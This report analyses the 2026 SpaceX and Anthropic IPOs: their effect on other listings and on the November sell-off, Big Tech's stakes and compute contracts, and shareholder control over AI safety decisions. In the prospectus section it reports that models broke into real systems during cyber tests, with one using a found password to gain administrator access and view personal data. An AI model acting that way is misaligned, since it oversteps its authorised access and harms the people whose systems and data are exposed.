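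Dealogic, a financial data firm, counted 64 IPOs on Nasdaq and 42 on the New York Stock Exchange, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Widens Nasdaq's 2026 Lead Over NYSE in U.S. Listings* (2026). Excluding the two giant IPOs, the other 104 companies raised $55 billion to $66 billion, depending on whether Dealogic's total included SpaceX's over-allotment shares. This is less than Renaissance's figure from two months earlier, so the two firms must count differently, perhaps in how they treat SK Hynix.

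The number of listings is less encouraging. Renaissance Capital (2026) counted 34 IPOs in the first quarter, down from 53 a year earlier, although they raised more money. The drop came before SpaceX sold any shares. Some companies may already have been avoiding its sale, but Marketplace's *Why have IPOs gotten so huge?* (2026) gives a simpler explanation: companies can now raise so much privately that they wait longer and are bigger when they list. The trend depends on which IPOs are counted. Stout (2026) used a broader definition than Renaissance and found 186 in the first half, up 12%. Renaissance leaves out shell companies that raise money to buy a business later.

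### The slow autumn

By October there were few new listings outside health care. Seven of the nine companies that went public that month were in biopharma, and the first three due in November were also in health care, according to Institutional Investor's *It's Biopharma or Bust for the IPO Market*. This is consistent with the large listings taking money from other companies, because technology and general funds had reason to save money for Anthropic, while specialist health-care funds had little.

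But investors also had a good reason to avoid new stocks altogether. In mid-November, the ten largest American IPOs of 2026 were trading on average 20.5% below their offer prices (Stenlund (2026), *Börsnoteringarna har slutat i fiasko*). SpaceX was still slightly above its offer price that week, so the average for the others was even lower. Investors with such losses will want a lower price from the next company, whoever else is selling shares. In October, Chittum (2026) even suggested in *Is Anthropic the IPO market’s last hope for 2026?* that Anthropic's listing might revive the market for everyone else.

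The most direct evidence of crowding out comes from Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America. According to EconoTimes, he said in mid-November that some smaller companies were moving their offerings to early 2027 to give investors time to absorb Anthropic's. He thought the deals were still viable. A bank that arranges share sales will know about such delays, though it also has an interest in calling them temporary. If the companies list in early 2027 at close to the prices they had hoped for, Anthropic's offering will only have delayed them by a few months, but the harm will be greater if they have to cancel or accept far less while the rest of the market holds up.

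The accounting firm EY expects worldwide IPO proceeds to rise 143% in 2026 while the number of listings falls 13% (孙, 2026, *报告显示：全球募资额同比大幅增长 头部项目集中度显著提升*). EY attributes the drop in listings to volatile markets. Jim Bianco, head of Bianco Research, had described a similar split in June. He thought investors had an unlimited appetite for AI while companies outside it were making no progress (董, *超级IPO、超级增发不断！天量融资之下，美股“核心亮点之一”已经没了*). If he is right, companies outside AI would have struggled even without the three large listings, because investors preferred AI.

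### Did investors sell other stocks to pay?

Fund flow figures can miss money moving from one company to another because they measure only what savers put into and take out of funds. If a manager sells $50 million of Nvidia and buys $50 million of Anthropic within the same fund, the figures don't change.

Prices are more useful, and they moved differently after the two sales. AI stocks still rose after SpaceX's IPO in June. Nvidia reached its highest price ever on October 6, almost four months later. By then, SpaceX's insiders had also become free to sell more than 1.9 billion shares. Nvidia might have risen further without SpaceX's listing. In November, by contrast, the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% on the day Anthropic started trading and another 5.3% the next day.

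The IPOs were only part of the new supply of stock. By early November, before Anthropic's sale, technology giants, chip companies and AI cloud providers had sold or priced more than $300 billion of new stock, according to The Information's *How Much More AI Stock Can the Market Absorb?*. Higher spending on technology had also reduced buybacks (EconoTimes' *U.S. Net Stock Issuance Turns Positive Amid AI Spending and New Financings* (2026)).

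American companies now issue more shares than they retire. Net issuance was $612.8 billion in the second quarter, compared with minus $602.9 billion in 2023, according to Federal Reserve data in Reuters' *Giant AI stock listings undercut key source of support for US stocks* (2026). The quarterly figure is presumably an annual rate, because Reuters attributes most of the $408 billion increase from the first quarter to SpaceX, which raised only $86 billion. If so, net issuance actually rose by a quarter of that amount, $102 billion, and SpaceX would account for most of it.

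This weakens Ritter's argument that companies return far more cash to investors through buybacks and dividends than IPOs raise from them. Buybacks exceeded new share issues for years, but they no longer do. The Fed's figure excludes dividends, so his argument may still hold overall.

JPMorgan estimated in June that net supply would reach $1.5 trillion over two years, 董 reported. By Gabaix and Koijen's estimate, that would leave the market about 11% lower than it would otherwise have been. The investment firm GMO warned of a potential 20% drop, according to International Business Times' *Could SpaceX And Anthropic's Record IPOs Undermine A Key Pillar* (2026). By the same estimate, share sales alone would cause a drop that large only if net supply reached about $2.8 trillion.

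### What 254 earlier IPOs did to other stocks

Braun and Larrain (2009), in *Do IPOs Affect the Prices of Other Stocks?*, studied markets small enough for one IPO to matter. They looked at 254 IPOs in 22 emerging markets from 1989 to 2002, each worth more than $20 million and the only one that large in its country that month.

Braun and Larrain sorted each country's existing stocks into as many as 17 industries and ranked the industries by how closely they tend to move with the newly listed company's industry. An investor who buys shares in a new steel company takes on more of the risks that machinery stocks carry, and so has more reason to sell machinery stocks than food stocks. They based the ranking on American data because local stocks might move together when the same conglomerate owns them, in which case the IPO could be news about all of them.

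In the month of the IPO, the industries most like the newcomer did 0.51% worse than the market and those least like it did 0.15% better, a gap of 0.66 percentage points. The gap in the month before was smaller and could have been chance. There was no gap the month after, and the earlier losses did not reverse. Trading in the similar industries had also returned to normal by then. Prices should have recovered if investors had only been short of cash for a few weeks, so Braun and Larrain concluded that the change was lasting. The pattern was slightly stronger when they left out the newcomer's own industry, so investors were probably not just worried about a new competitor.

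Comparing stocks in the same country and month removes the effect of anything that moves the whole market, such as an election or a change in interest rates. For the same reason, the comparison cannot show whether an IPO lowers the whole market. The average return in an IPO month was minus 0.30%, too small to distinguish from zero.

The average IPO in the study equaled 0.25% of its country's stock market. SpaceX's equaled about 0.12% of the S&P 500's $69 trillion, and Anthropic's, with the private placement, about 0.17%. Together they were slightly larger than the study's average IPO. If American investors behaved like those in the study, the stocks most like SpaceX and Anthropic would have lost roughly half a percent compared with the market.

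Even that could be too high, because Braun and Larrain found no effect in developed markets, and the effect was strongest where foreigners had the most trouble buying. But IPOs in developed markets were tiny compared with those markets, and they thought a wave of large ones could have an effect there too. *Are there pricing spillovers within ETFs?*, by Braun and Wagner, found a similar effect in emerging-market corporate bonds. When a new bond joined an exchange-traded fund, similar bonds in the fund lost value compared with the rest, though part of the loss was temporary.

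### The November sell-off

From October 6 to November 20, the Nasdaq Composite fell 17.9%, the S&P 500 fell 11.6% and Nvidia fell 47.5%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Reporters gave many reasons for the declines that were unrelated to new shares.

One was opposition to data centres, which voters backed limits on building in nearly every local ballot on the subject on November 3. Two days later, shares of companies that make chips and networking equipment plunged (Oreskovic (2026), *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). By November 6 the Nasdaq was in a correction, meaning more than 10% below its recent high (Stanciuc (2026), *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*).

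Nvidia had its own problems. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was leaving after a scandal, and on November 20 Reuters reported that the SEC was investigating its accounting. Its shares fell 14% that day, although it had just published strong results and raised its revenue forecast. The day before, a short-seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls, had published a critical report on the rival chipmaker AMD (Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026)).

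Investors also doubted that spending on AI would pay off, and credit was getting tighter. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达暴跌14%，Anthropic IPO次日险破发，AI交易雪崩，纳指跌超5%！发生了什么？* (2026) adds that investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today. Many of them owned the same AI stocks and tried to sell at the same time.

The market's steep fall by the close on November 20 also suggests that much of Anthropic's 8.5% drop that day had little to do with the company itself.

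### Was the new supply one of the causes?

The Nasdaq Composite had already fallen about 11% from its October 6 level by the close on November 18, before Anthropic's shares began trading. That was well over half of the total fall. Anthropic's sale could still have been a cause, because investors had known for weeks that it was coming and may have sold other stocks early to have cash ready.

The week of the listing was also by far the worst of the period. The Nasdaq Composite lost about 10% and the S&P 500 lost 8.6%, nearly three-quarters of its total decline since October 6. This is some evidence that the new supply of shares was to blame.

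The supply of new shares was probably too small to be the main cause of the fall. The S&P 500's 11.6% drop erased roughly $8 trillion, while Anthropic raised $119.5 billion, including the private placement. If each dollar of new shares took $5 off the market's value, as Gabaix and Koijen estimate, the sale would explain about $600 billion, or 7% of the fall. The highest estimate of that multiplier, 20, would explain 30%. Nvidia alone lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value, over 20 times what Anthropic raised.

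Anthropic's IPO may also have hurt other stocks by disappointing investors. Mark Hackett, the chief market strategist at Nationwide, told Bomey that it "quickly turned into a sentiment inflection point" when the shares fell from their opening price and dragged other AI stocks down. If so, investors still had the money to buy other AI stocks but no longer wanted to.

The evidence from the following week was mixed. On November 25, AI infrastructure stocks fell while Anthropic rose (Deutscher (2026), *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*), as they would if investors were selling infrastructure stocks to buy Anthropic. But chip stocks and Anthropic rose together on November 27, which is consistent with investors becoming more optimistic about AI in general.

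### What could settle it

Timing can't separate these causes, because too much happened in the same week. Longer histories also leave the cause unclear. BCA Research, an investment research firm, studied about 12,000 IPOs over 40 years and found that the S&P 500 usually did worse than normal in the year after a large one, with a median gain of 8%, 董 reported. But companies go public when valuations are strong, as Spatt noted, and that could explain the weaker returns. In 2021, companies sold shares at a similar pace and the S&P 500 still rose 27%, though a slump followed in 2022.

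A better test would copy Braun and Larrain's method, ranking American stocks by how much they resemble Anthropic and checking whether the closest ones fell most when it sold its shares. Chipmakers would make the result harder to interpret. Investors might sell Nvidia to buy Anthropic, but a bigger IPO is also good for Nvidia's business because Anthropic will spend much of the new money on chips. Watkins (2026), in *Stock market sell-off deepens as Anthropic slides*, noted that stocks along the supply chain moved on even small news about the deal's size or price. Those movements could reflect either effect. Limiting the test to AI companies that sell nothing to Anthropic would give a clearer result.

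Fund disclosures due in mid-February could also help, because they will show which large managers bought Anthropic shares by the end of December. Researchers could compare the stocks those managers already owned in September with similar stocks owned by managers who bought no Anthropic shares. Both groups of stocks were exposed to the same votes, interest-rate fears and news from Nvidia. The comparison would be most revealing just after the evening of November 18, when Anthropic's enlarged offering added about $13 billion of supply at short notice. If the first group fell noticeably further than the second over the next two days, the new supply probably contributed to the decline.

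## Could pure AI companies end Big Tech's hold on AI investment?

In June 2026 the financial news site Benzinga argued that the three listings could change which shares people buy to invest in AI. Until then, nobody could buy OpenAI or Anthropic on an exchange, so investors bought companies that owned part of them or supplied them. They could invest indirectly in OpenAI through Microsoft, which had put more than $13 billion into it, and in Anthropic through Alphabet and Amazon. Nvidia sold chips to the whole industry. Once the AI developers list, investors can own them directly, so they may sell shares in companies like Nvidia because they no longer need them as substitutes, and not only to raise cash for an IPO. Big Tech could then lose some of its valuation as money moves to the developers.

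Big Tech here means Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Apple and Nvidia. Its hold on AI investment could mean that its shares are the only way to invest in AI, that it makes up most of AI companies' market value, or that it controls the computing power they need. The listings have affected these three things very differently.

### Is Big Tech still the only way to invest?

Of the three, only Anthropic is a pure-play AI company, meaning a listed company whose business is almost entirely AI. OpenAI would be another if it listed. SpaceX earned about 52% of its third-quarter revenue from AI and the rest from satellites and rockets. Part of that AI revenue is rent from Anthropic, so buying SpaceX shares for the AI business is partly another indirect investment in Anthropic.

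Benzinga's argument assumes that investors bought Big Tech mainly as a substitute for shares in pure AI companies, which fits some shareholders better than others. Someone who bought Microsoft for its OpenAI stake might well switch if OpenAI listed. But Alphabet develops its own Gemini models, so an investor who expects those to win has no reason to sell when a competitor goes public. Nvidia sells chips to many competing developers, so its shareholders can profit from rising AI spending without guessing which developer will succeed. They would lose that advantage by switching to Anthropic.

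There also aren't enough Anthropic shares for investors to switch on a large scale. All the shares sold in its IPO were worth about $136 billion at the December 3 price of $121.04. Ten AI-related companies in the S&P 500 were worth about $28 trillion, according to The Economist's June figures. If their shareholders wanted to move 1% of that into Anthropic, they would need $280 billion of shares, about twice the value of those sold in the IPO. They would have to bid the price up until insiders agreed to sell, and most insiders can't sell yet.

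Savers who hold index funds have even less choice. Anthropic can't join the S&P 500 before November 2027, so until then funds that track the index will own Anthropic only through companies such as Amazon and Alphabet. When Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 on December 21, the index will count only about 3.4 billion of its shares, worth $409 billion at the December 3 price, or about a quarter of its market capitalisation. Anthropic is almost as valuable as Meta, but savers in a Nasdaq-100 fund will own far less of it than they would if the index counted all its shares.

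SoftBank owns a large stake in OpenAI, and its shares fell by as much as 13% in one day in June after news that OpenAI would stay private for longer. If investors had been paying extra for SoftBank because they couldn't buy OpenAI, the news should have raised its share price. They were probably more worried about when SoftBank could cash in its stake, or that the delay was a bad sign for OpenAI. One day's trading is weak evidence, and SoftBank has other large investments, but the fall suggests that investors weren't paying a large premium for indirect ownership of OpenAI.

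Anyone with a brokerage account can now own a leading AI developer directly, so Big Tech is no longer the only way to invest in one. This part of Benzinga's argument has held up best. Investors can't yet buy OpenAI this way, and savers who own only an S&P 500 fund won't notice the difference for at least a year.

### Has market value moved away from Big Tech?

Within three weeks of listing, Anthropic had nearly overtaken Meta in market value. On December 3 it was worth about $50 billion less than Meta, according to MarketWatch, and SpaceX was worth more than either.

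| Company | Date | Market capitalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | November 20 | about $2.8tn |
| SpaceX | December 4 | $1.79tn |
| Meta | December 3 | $1.63tn |
| Anthropic | December 3 | $1.58tn |

(Nvidia's figure follows from its loss of about $2.5 trillion in a 47.5% fall. SpaceX's uses its October share count.)

The gap between Anthropic and Meta is small enough that the choice of share count matters. Anthropic gave 847 million shares to its Public Benefit Fund, which a wholly owned subsidiary holds. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) explained in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* that these shares are legally outstanding but that the company's accounts exclude them. Without them, Anthropic was worth about $1.52 trillion on December 3, clearly less than Meta.

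SpaceX and Anthropic together were worth about $3.4 trillion in early December. If the listed AI market consisted only of these two and The Economist's ten companies at their June values, the newcomers would make up 11% of it, up from nothing before June. Most of that increase happened automatically when the companies listed, because private investors had already valued SpaceX at $1.25 trillion in February and Anthropic at $965 billion in May. Listing them lowers Big Tech's share of the listed market even if nobody sells any Microsoft shares.

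#### What Big Tech owns of Anthropic

Big Tech also owns a large part of the company that is expected to replace it as an AI investment. Cape Fear Advisors took the holdings below from the final prospectus. The percentages exclude the over-allotment shares, which would lower them slightly if included.

| Holder | Shares | Part of the company | Worth at $121.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, shares | 1,936m | 14.6% | $234bn |
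| Amazon, notes not yet converted | 1,548m | | $187bn |
| Google | 1,775m | 13.4% | $215bn |
| Nvidia | 120m | 0.9% | $15bn |
| Microsoft, bought in November | 12m | 0.1% | $1.5bn |

Amazon and Google hold more than three times as many Anthropic shares as the IPO sold to the public. Almost none of their shares carry an ordinary vote. Converting all its notes at once would increase Amazon's stake to 23.6%, but a 12% ownership cap, evidently measured on a wider share count, prevents this for now.

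Amazon got this stake cheaply. Its notes convert at about $3.37 a share, a price set long before the IPO. Amazon's quarterly report listed $18 billion invested in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). On December 3 the shares and notes together were worth about $422 billion.

These stakes weaken the idea that Anthropic's gain must be Big Tech's loss. When Anthropic's market capitalisation rises by $100, the value of Amazon's and Google's shares in it rises by about $28, and Amazon's notes gain value too. Between the IPO and December 3, Amazon's claim grew by about $133 billion and Google's by $68 billion. An investor who sold Amazon shares to buy Anthropic shares during those weeks helped raise the value of Amazon's claim.

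The listing made these stakes easier to value. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that on September 30 Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic recorded the same notes at $130.5 billion. Some difference is normal because a borrower's estimate also reflects its own credit risk, but $15.7 billion is a lot. At the December 3 share price, the notes were worth about $223 billion. Anyone valuing Amazon can now update that figure every day instead of waiting for a funding round. If investors had been underestimating the stake, this could increase demand for Amazon's shares, the opposite of what Benzinga's argument implies.

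But they may have had little reason to overlook it. Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, Fortune (2026) reported in June.

#### What share prices show

Nvidia is the clearest example of a Big Tech company losing value in 2026, but the timing of its decline doesn't fit the argument well. Its shares kept rising for almost four months after SpaceX listed, though this is only weak evidence against the argument because SpaceX is a poor substitute for Nvidia. Most of the autumn fall in Nvidia's shares came before Anthropic's began trading, and Nvidia also had problems of its own. Daily price movements in the week after Anthropic's IPO gave mixed evidence.

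Amazon would provide a better test than Nvidia because the effect of its Anthropic stake is easy to calculate. On a day with little other technology news, a rise in Anthropic's shares might add $20 billion to the value of Amazon's stake. If Amazon's market value also rises by about $20 billion, investors are treating the stake only as an asset. If it regularly rises by much less, some investors may be selling Amazon to buy Anthropic directly. Researchers would need many such days, since ordinary movements in Amazon's share price could easily hide a $20 billion change.

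So far, pure AI companies have added to the market value of listed AI companies more than they have taken from Big Tech. Big Tech's lead shrank in the autumn, mostly because Nvidia fell so much. Anthropic's near tie with Meta shows how much investors now value a pure AI company, but it isn't evidence that the money came out of Meta.

### Who controls the computing?

Benzinga's article also predicted that the listings would expose how money circulates among AI companies, and Anthropic's prospectus did so in detail. Before that, outsiders relied heavily on press reports and on suppliers' filings, which often don't name the customer. Cape Fear Advisors found that Alphabet's filings describe Anthropic only as "a private company". Of 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and landlords, only four appeared by name in both sides' filings.

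Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google through July 2033 and $110.0 billion with Amazon through April 2036. Its minimum with Microsoft rose from $44.9 billion in early November to $47.2 billion by the final prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the three minimums at roughly $34 billion a year if spread evenly over the contracts. That is about half of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue.

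Anthropic depends on Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon more than they depend on it. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's yearly commitment to each equals about 4% of Alphabet's revenue, 2.1% of Microsoft's and 1.5% of Amazon's. Those companies would be disappointed to lose Anthropic's business, but without their computing Anthropic could be unable to serve many of its customers. The contracts protect both sides to some extent. Anthropic can cancel the Google and Amazon agreements only after a serious breach, and it can cancel any part of Microsoft's capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

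Big Tech also helps Anthropic find customers. Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The share was 48% a year earlier, so Anthropic has become slightly less dependent on these marketplaces even as its sales grew rapidly. Anthropic says in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

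#### Money that comes back to the investor

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products. Google paid about $10 billion for Anthropic shares in the November placement. At the average rate of its minimum contract, Anthropic would pay Google the same sum in just over seven months. Google would then have its cash back, the shares and $10 billion of extra revenue, but it would have to bear the cost of providing the computing.

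Some of the financing depends on the purchases. Amazon has offered Anthropic up to $15 billion more in $5 billion installments, each available once Anthropic reaches an agreed level of computing capacity under their contracts, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and installed its chips, but it paid half of that early, in the November placement, Zinner reported. Amazon can also choose to recover some older loans by deducting them from what it owes Anthropic for other business.

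A supplier that funds its customers can make demand for its products look stronger than it is. If Google gave $10 billion to a company with no customers and the company spent it all on Google's computing, Google would report $10 billion of sales even though no outside user had wanted that computing. Investors might then value Google more highly, making it easier for Google to finance the next round.

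Anthropic is a long way from that example. Computing and infrastructure cost it $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58 cents of each dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2025, those costs were about twice its revenue. Revenue from customers now covers the computing bill, so the suppliers' investments mainly pay for growth. A sceptic can still object that Google, Amazon and Microsoft are among those customers, and that the share prices depend on growth. If outside demand stopped growing, the suppliers would lose future sales and much of the value of their shares at the same time.

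#### Where a dollar raised goes

Investors paid $119.5 billion in Anthropic's IPO and private placement. Google and Nvidia supplied $10 billion each and Microsoft $1 billion, so about 18% of the money came from Big Tech.

If Anthropic spent that dollar on computing in the same proportions as its $895.4 billion of commitments, Google would receive 13.5 cents, Amazon 12 cents and Microsoft 5 cents, or about 31 cents in total. The other 69 cents would go to suppliers outside Big Tech, including Broadcom, SpaceX and the internet company Akamai.

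Those suppliers might spend 55 of their 69 cents on chips and other hardware, which make up around 80% of a data centre's cost by Tully's estimate. Big Tech would end up with 86 cents of the dollar if Nvidia and Google designed and sold all of that hardware, and only the original 31 cents if they sold none. The real figure is somewhere in between, because Broadcom, AMD and memory-chip makers also get a share and landlords keep some profit.

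On these assumptions, Big Tech gets back at least 13 cents more than it put in. Anthropic will spend some of the money on other things, which would lower all the amounts received, and will spread much of its computing spending over many years. But an investor who chose Anthropic to avoid Big Tech would still be financing purchases from it.

#### SpaceX as a landlord

SpaceX has become a large exception to Big Tech's control of computing. Its xAI division built a supercomputer called Colossus in Memphis to train the Grok models. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.25 billion a month for all of the site's computing capacity, according to aninformedcitizen in *The Circuit*. In early June Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for similar capacity. The two deals total about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's revenue in 2025.

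Google's lease is surprising because Google, by some measures, owns more AI computing than any other company. It planned to spend $180 billion to $190 billion on more in 2026, and still called the SpaceX capacity a bridge until its own was ready. Even the richest Big Tech companies were evidently short of computing, so a newcomer with a finished data centre could lease capacity to them.

Anthropic's lease has since grown much larger, and Zinner reports that it covers up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia-based computing into 2029. Anthropic expected the payments to reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity in December 2026. That would be about 63% of SpaceX's revenue, by Cape Fear Advisors' measure. But either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after periods that end in January and March 2027. SpaceX therefore depends on Anthropic far more than Google or Amazon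 does, and has much weaker protection if Anthropic leaves.

*The Circuit* argues that SpaceX used its rivals' success to finance its own expansion. In this account, the rent supported SpaceX's valuation, the valuation let it fund more data centres, and the prospect of those data centres pushed the other developers to raise money to rent them. This is plausible, and the leases did come shortly before the IPO. But SpaceX's $1.77 trillion valuation was about 68 times the yearly rent agreed by June, so investors must have been counting on much more than those two leases, including Starlink and computing that SpaceX had not yet built.

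Renting from SpaceX also gives developers only limited independence from Big Tech. SpaceX can compete with Amazon and Google for tenants, which should help Anthropic negotiate. But it fills its data centers with Nvidia chips, so part of the rent covers what it paid Nvidia. SpaceX also makes its own models, so a developer that leaves Google's cloud for SpaceX's is still renting from a competitor.

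#### Could new money loosen the hold?

Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, compared with $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after September 30. The difference gives it some freedom to choose where it gets its next computing capacity. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company plans to set up its own data centres. Owning the sites would give it more control over when they open and how it uses them.

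Big Tech's chips are harder to avoid. In addition to its minimum contract with Google, Anthropic has agreed to buy computing based on Google's TPU chips for delivery from 2028 to 2031, at an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion. Some of that money will go to other providers, but all of the capacity will run on Google's chips. Anthropic can now more easily make AMD, Google and Nvidia compete for its business, and AMD has a financial reason to help.

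Big Tech's control of computing has therefore barely weakened. The three large clouds account for less than a third of Anthropic's commitments, so they don't have a monopoly on data centres. But Anthropic can't easily leave its contracts with them for years, and data centres owned by other companies also use Nvidia's and Google's chips. In the short run, the IPO makes those contracts safer for Big Tech because Anthropic has more cash to pay them. Big Tech's control would weaken significantly if Anthropic ran a large share of its models in its own data centres, on chips from outside Big Tech, but that would take years even with the money already available.

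## What say do shareholders get over AI safety decisions?

Amazon and Google own more than a quarter of Anthropic but have almost no vote in how it is run. People who bought shares in the November IPO can vote but, like SpaceX's public shareholders, don't have enough votes to decide anything. At all three companies, a small group chooses the board, and the board and executives decide whether to release a model.

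### Musk's control of SpaceX

SpaceX sold the public Class A shares, which carry one vote each; its Class B shares carry ten. In May Musk held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, giving him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026). Those figures imply that the 639 million shares sold in the IPO carry about 1% of the votes, although they make up nearly 5% of the company.

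At SpaceX, Class B shareholders elect most of the directors, and both classes together elect the rest. Musk has enough votes to decide both elections, according to the company's *S-1/A*. Only Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. A group of fund overseers objected in a letter that he could therefore be fired only if he voted against himself (Fortune, 2026). Directors who tried to stop him from releasing a new Grok model would risk losing their seats.

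Shareholders would also find it hard to sue. SpaceX's bylaws send many disputes to arbitration, a private hearing instead of a court case, and waive jury trials and class actions, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026). A class action lets many people with small losses share one set of lawyers. Someone who bought 100 shares at $135 can lose at most $13,500, which might not cover the cost of arguing a complicated case alone.

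Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, asked the SEC on June 10 to delay SpaceX's IPO. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Calls on SEC to Delay SpaceX IPO* (2026) cites a "flawed governance structure" as one reason. SpaceX priced its shares the next day.

### Anthropic's founders and its Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It has five classes of shares, which separate voting rights from financial rights.

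| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and other partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
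| E | Employees other than the founders | A few matters only | No |

The founders also hold about 240 million Class A shares each, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. That brings their share of the vote on ordinary matters to roughly 61%. The shares sold in the IPO carry about 7% of the vote, more than the equivalent shares at SpaceX but too few to block a decision. Anthropic told investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

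The founders' special share lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain in their joint company for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to keep the five trustees free of any financial interest in the company, so they can weigh the public's interests as well as shareholders'. The four current trustees are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist.

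Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. He also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If he is right, the trustees can restrain the founders only while enough employees side with the trustees.

Ordinary shareholders can't easily enforce the Trust's terms. To sue, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year, and must keep them throughout the case (Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). Ten percent of the Class A shares is about 773 million shares, worth $94 billion at the December 3 price. Investors who first bought in the IPO can't meet the one-year requirement before November 2027.

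Shareholders can more easily sue over how directors balanced profit and purpose. Delaware law allows this at a listed public benefit corporation if the shareholders suing together own at least $2 million of shares, or 2% of the company if that is less. They could argue that the directors were either too cautious or not cautious enough. But they would probably lose most cases, because the law protects an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it.

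### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, the Foundation appoints the business's directors and can remove them. It owned about 26% of the business at the time, so its control comes from special rights rather than the size of its stake.

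OpenAI's terms go further on safety than Anthropic's duty to balance interests. When OpenAI's directors decide a safety or security question, they may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation's board can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk limits. Shareholders can't vote to reverse such a decision. OpenAI could still change these arrangements before it lists, and it will have to explain in its S-1 what public shareholders may vote on and how they may sue.

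These powers may be harder to use than they look. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to fire Altman, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. A trust or foundation that blocked a major release might also face a threat of mass resignations, especially if the staff owned shares that would fall in value.

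### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it may delay a model, restrict who can use it or withhold it from general use. Before each release, a team tests whether the model could help cyberattackers. Under the company's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its risk assessments and release plans are good enough. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must both approve.

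The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks.

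Anthropic also said its most capable models could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and admitted that its safeguards "are incomplete" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. The insurance industry may not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophe (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

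Other warnings concern the government. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic is challenging the label in court, with mixed results so far, and told investors that the dispute could damage its reputation and sales whoever wins. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warned that its views on safety could bring "political backlash" and harsher regulation than its competitors face.

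Mills called the filing unusually candid. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. A long list of risks is weak evidence of caution, because a company that warns investors about a danger is harder to sue when it happens. Anthropic's account of what it has already done is more informative. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports the company's disclosure that it put off training a new frontier model to strengthen its protection against theft. That shows it can accept a delay, though preventing theft also protects a very expensive asset.

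### Could a share price weaken caution?

Shareholders who can't outvote the founders can still sell their shares, which can lower the share price. A lower price makes fundraising and acquisitions more expensive. Each $10 fall in Anthropic's share price also takes about $2.4 billion off the value of each founder's holding, although the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

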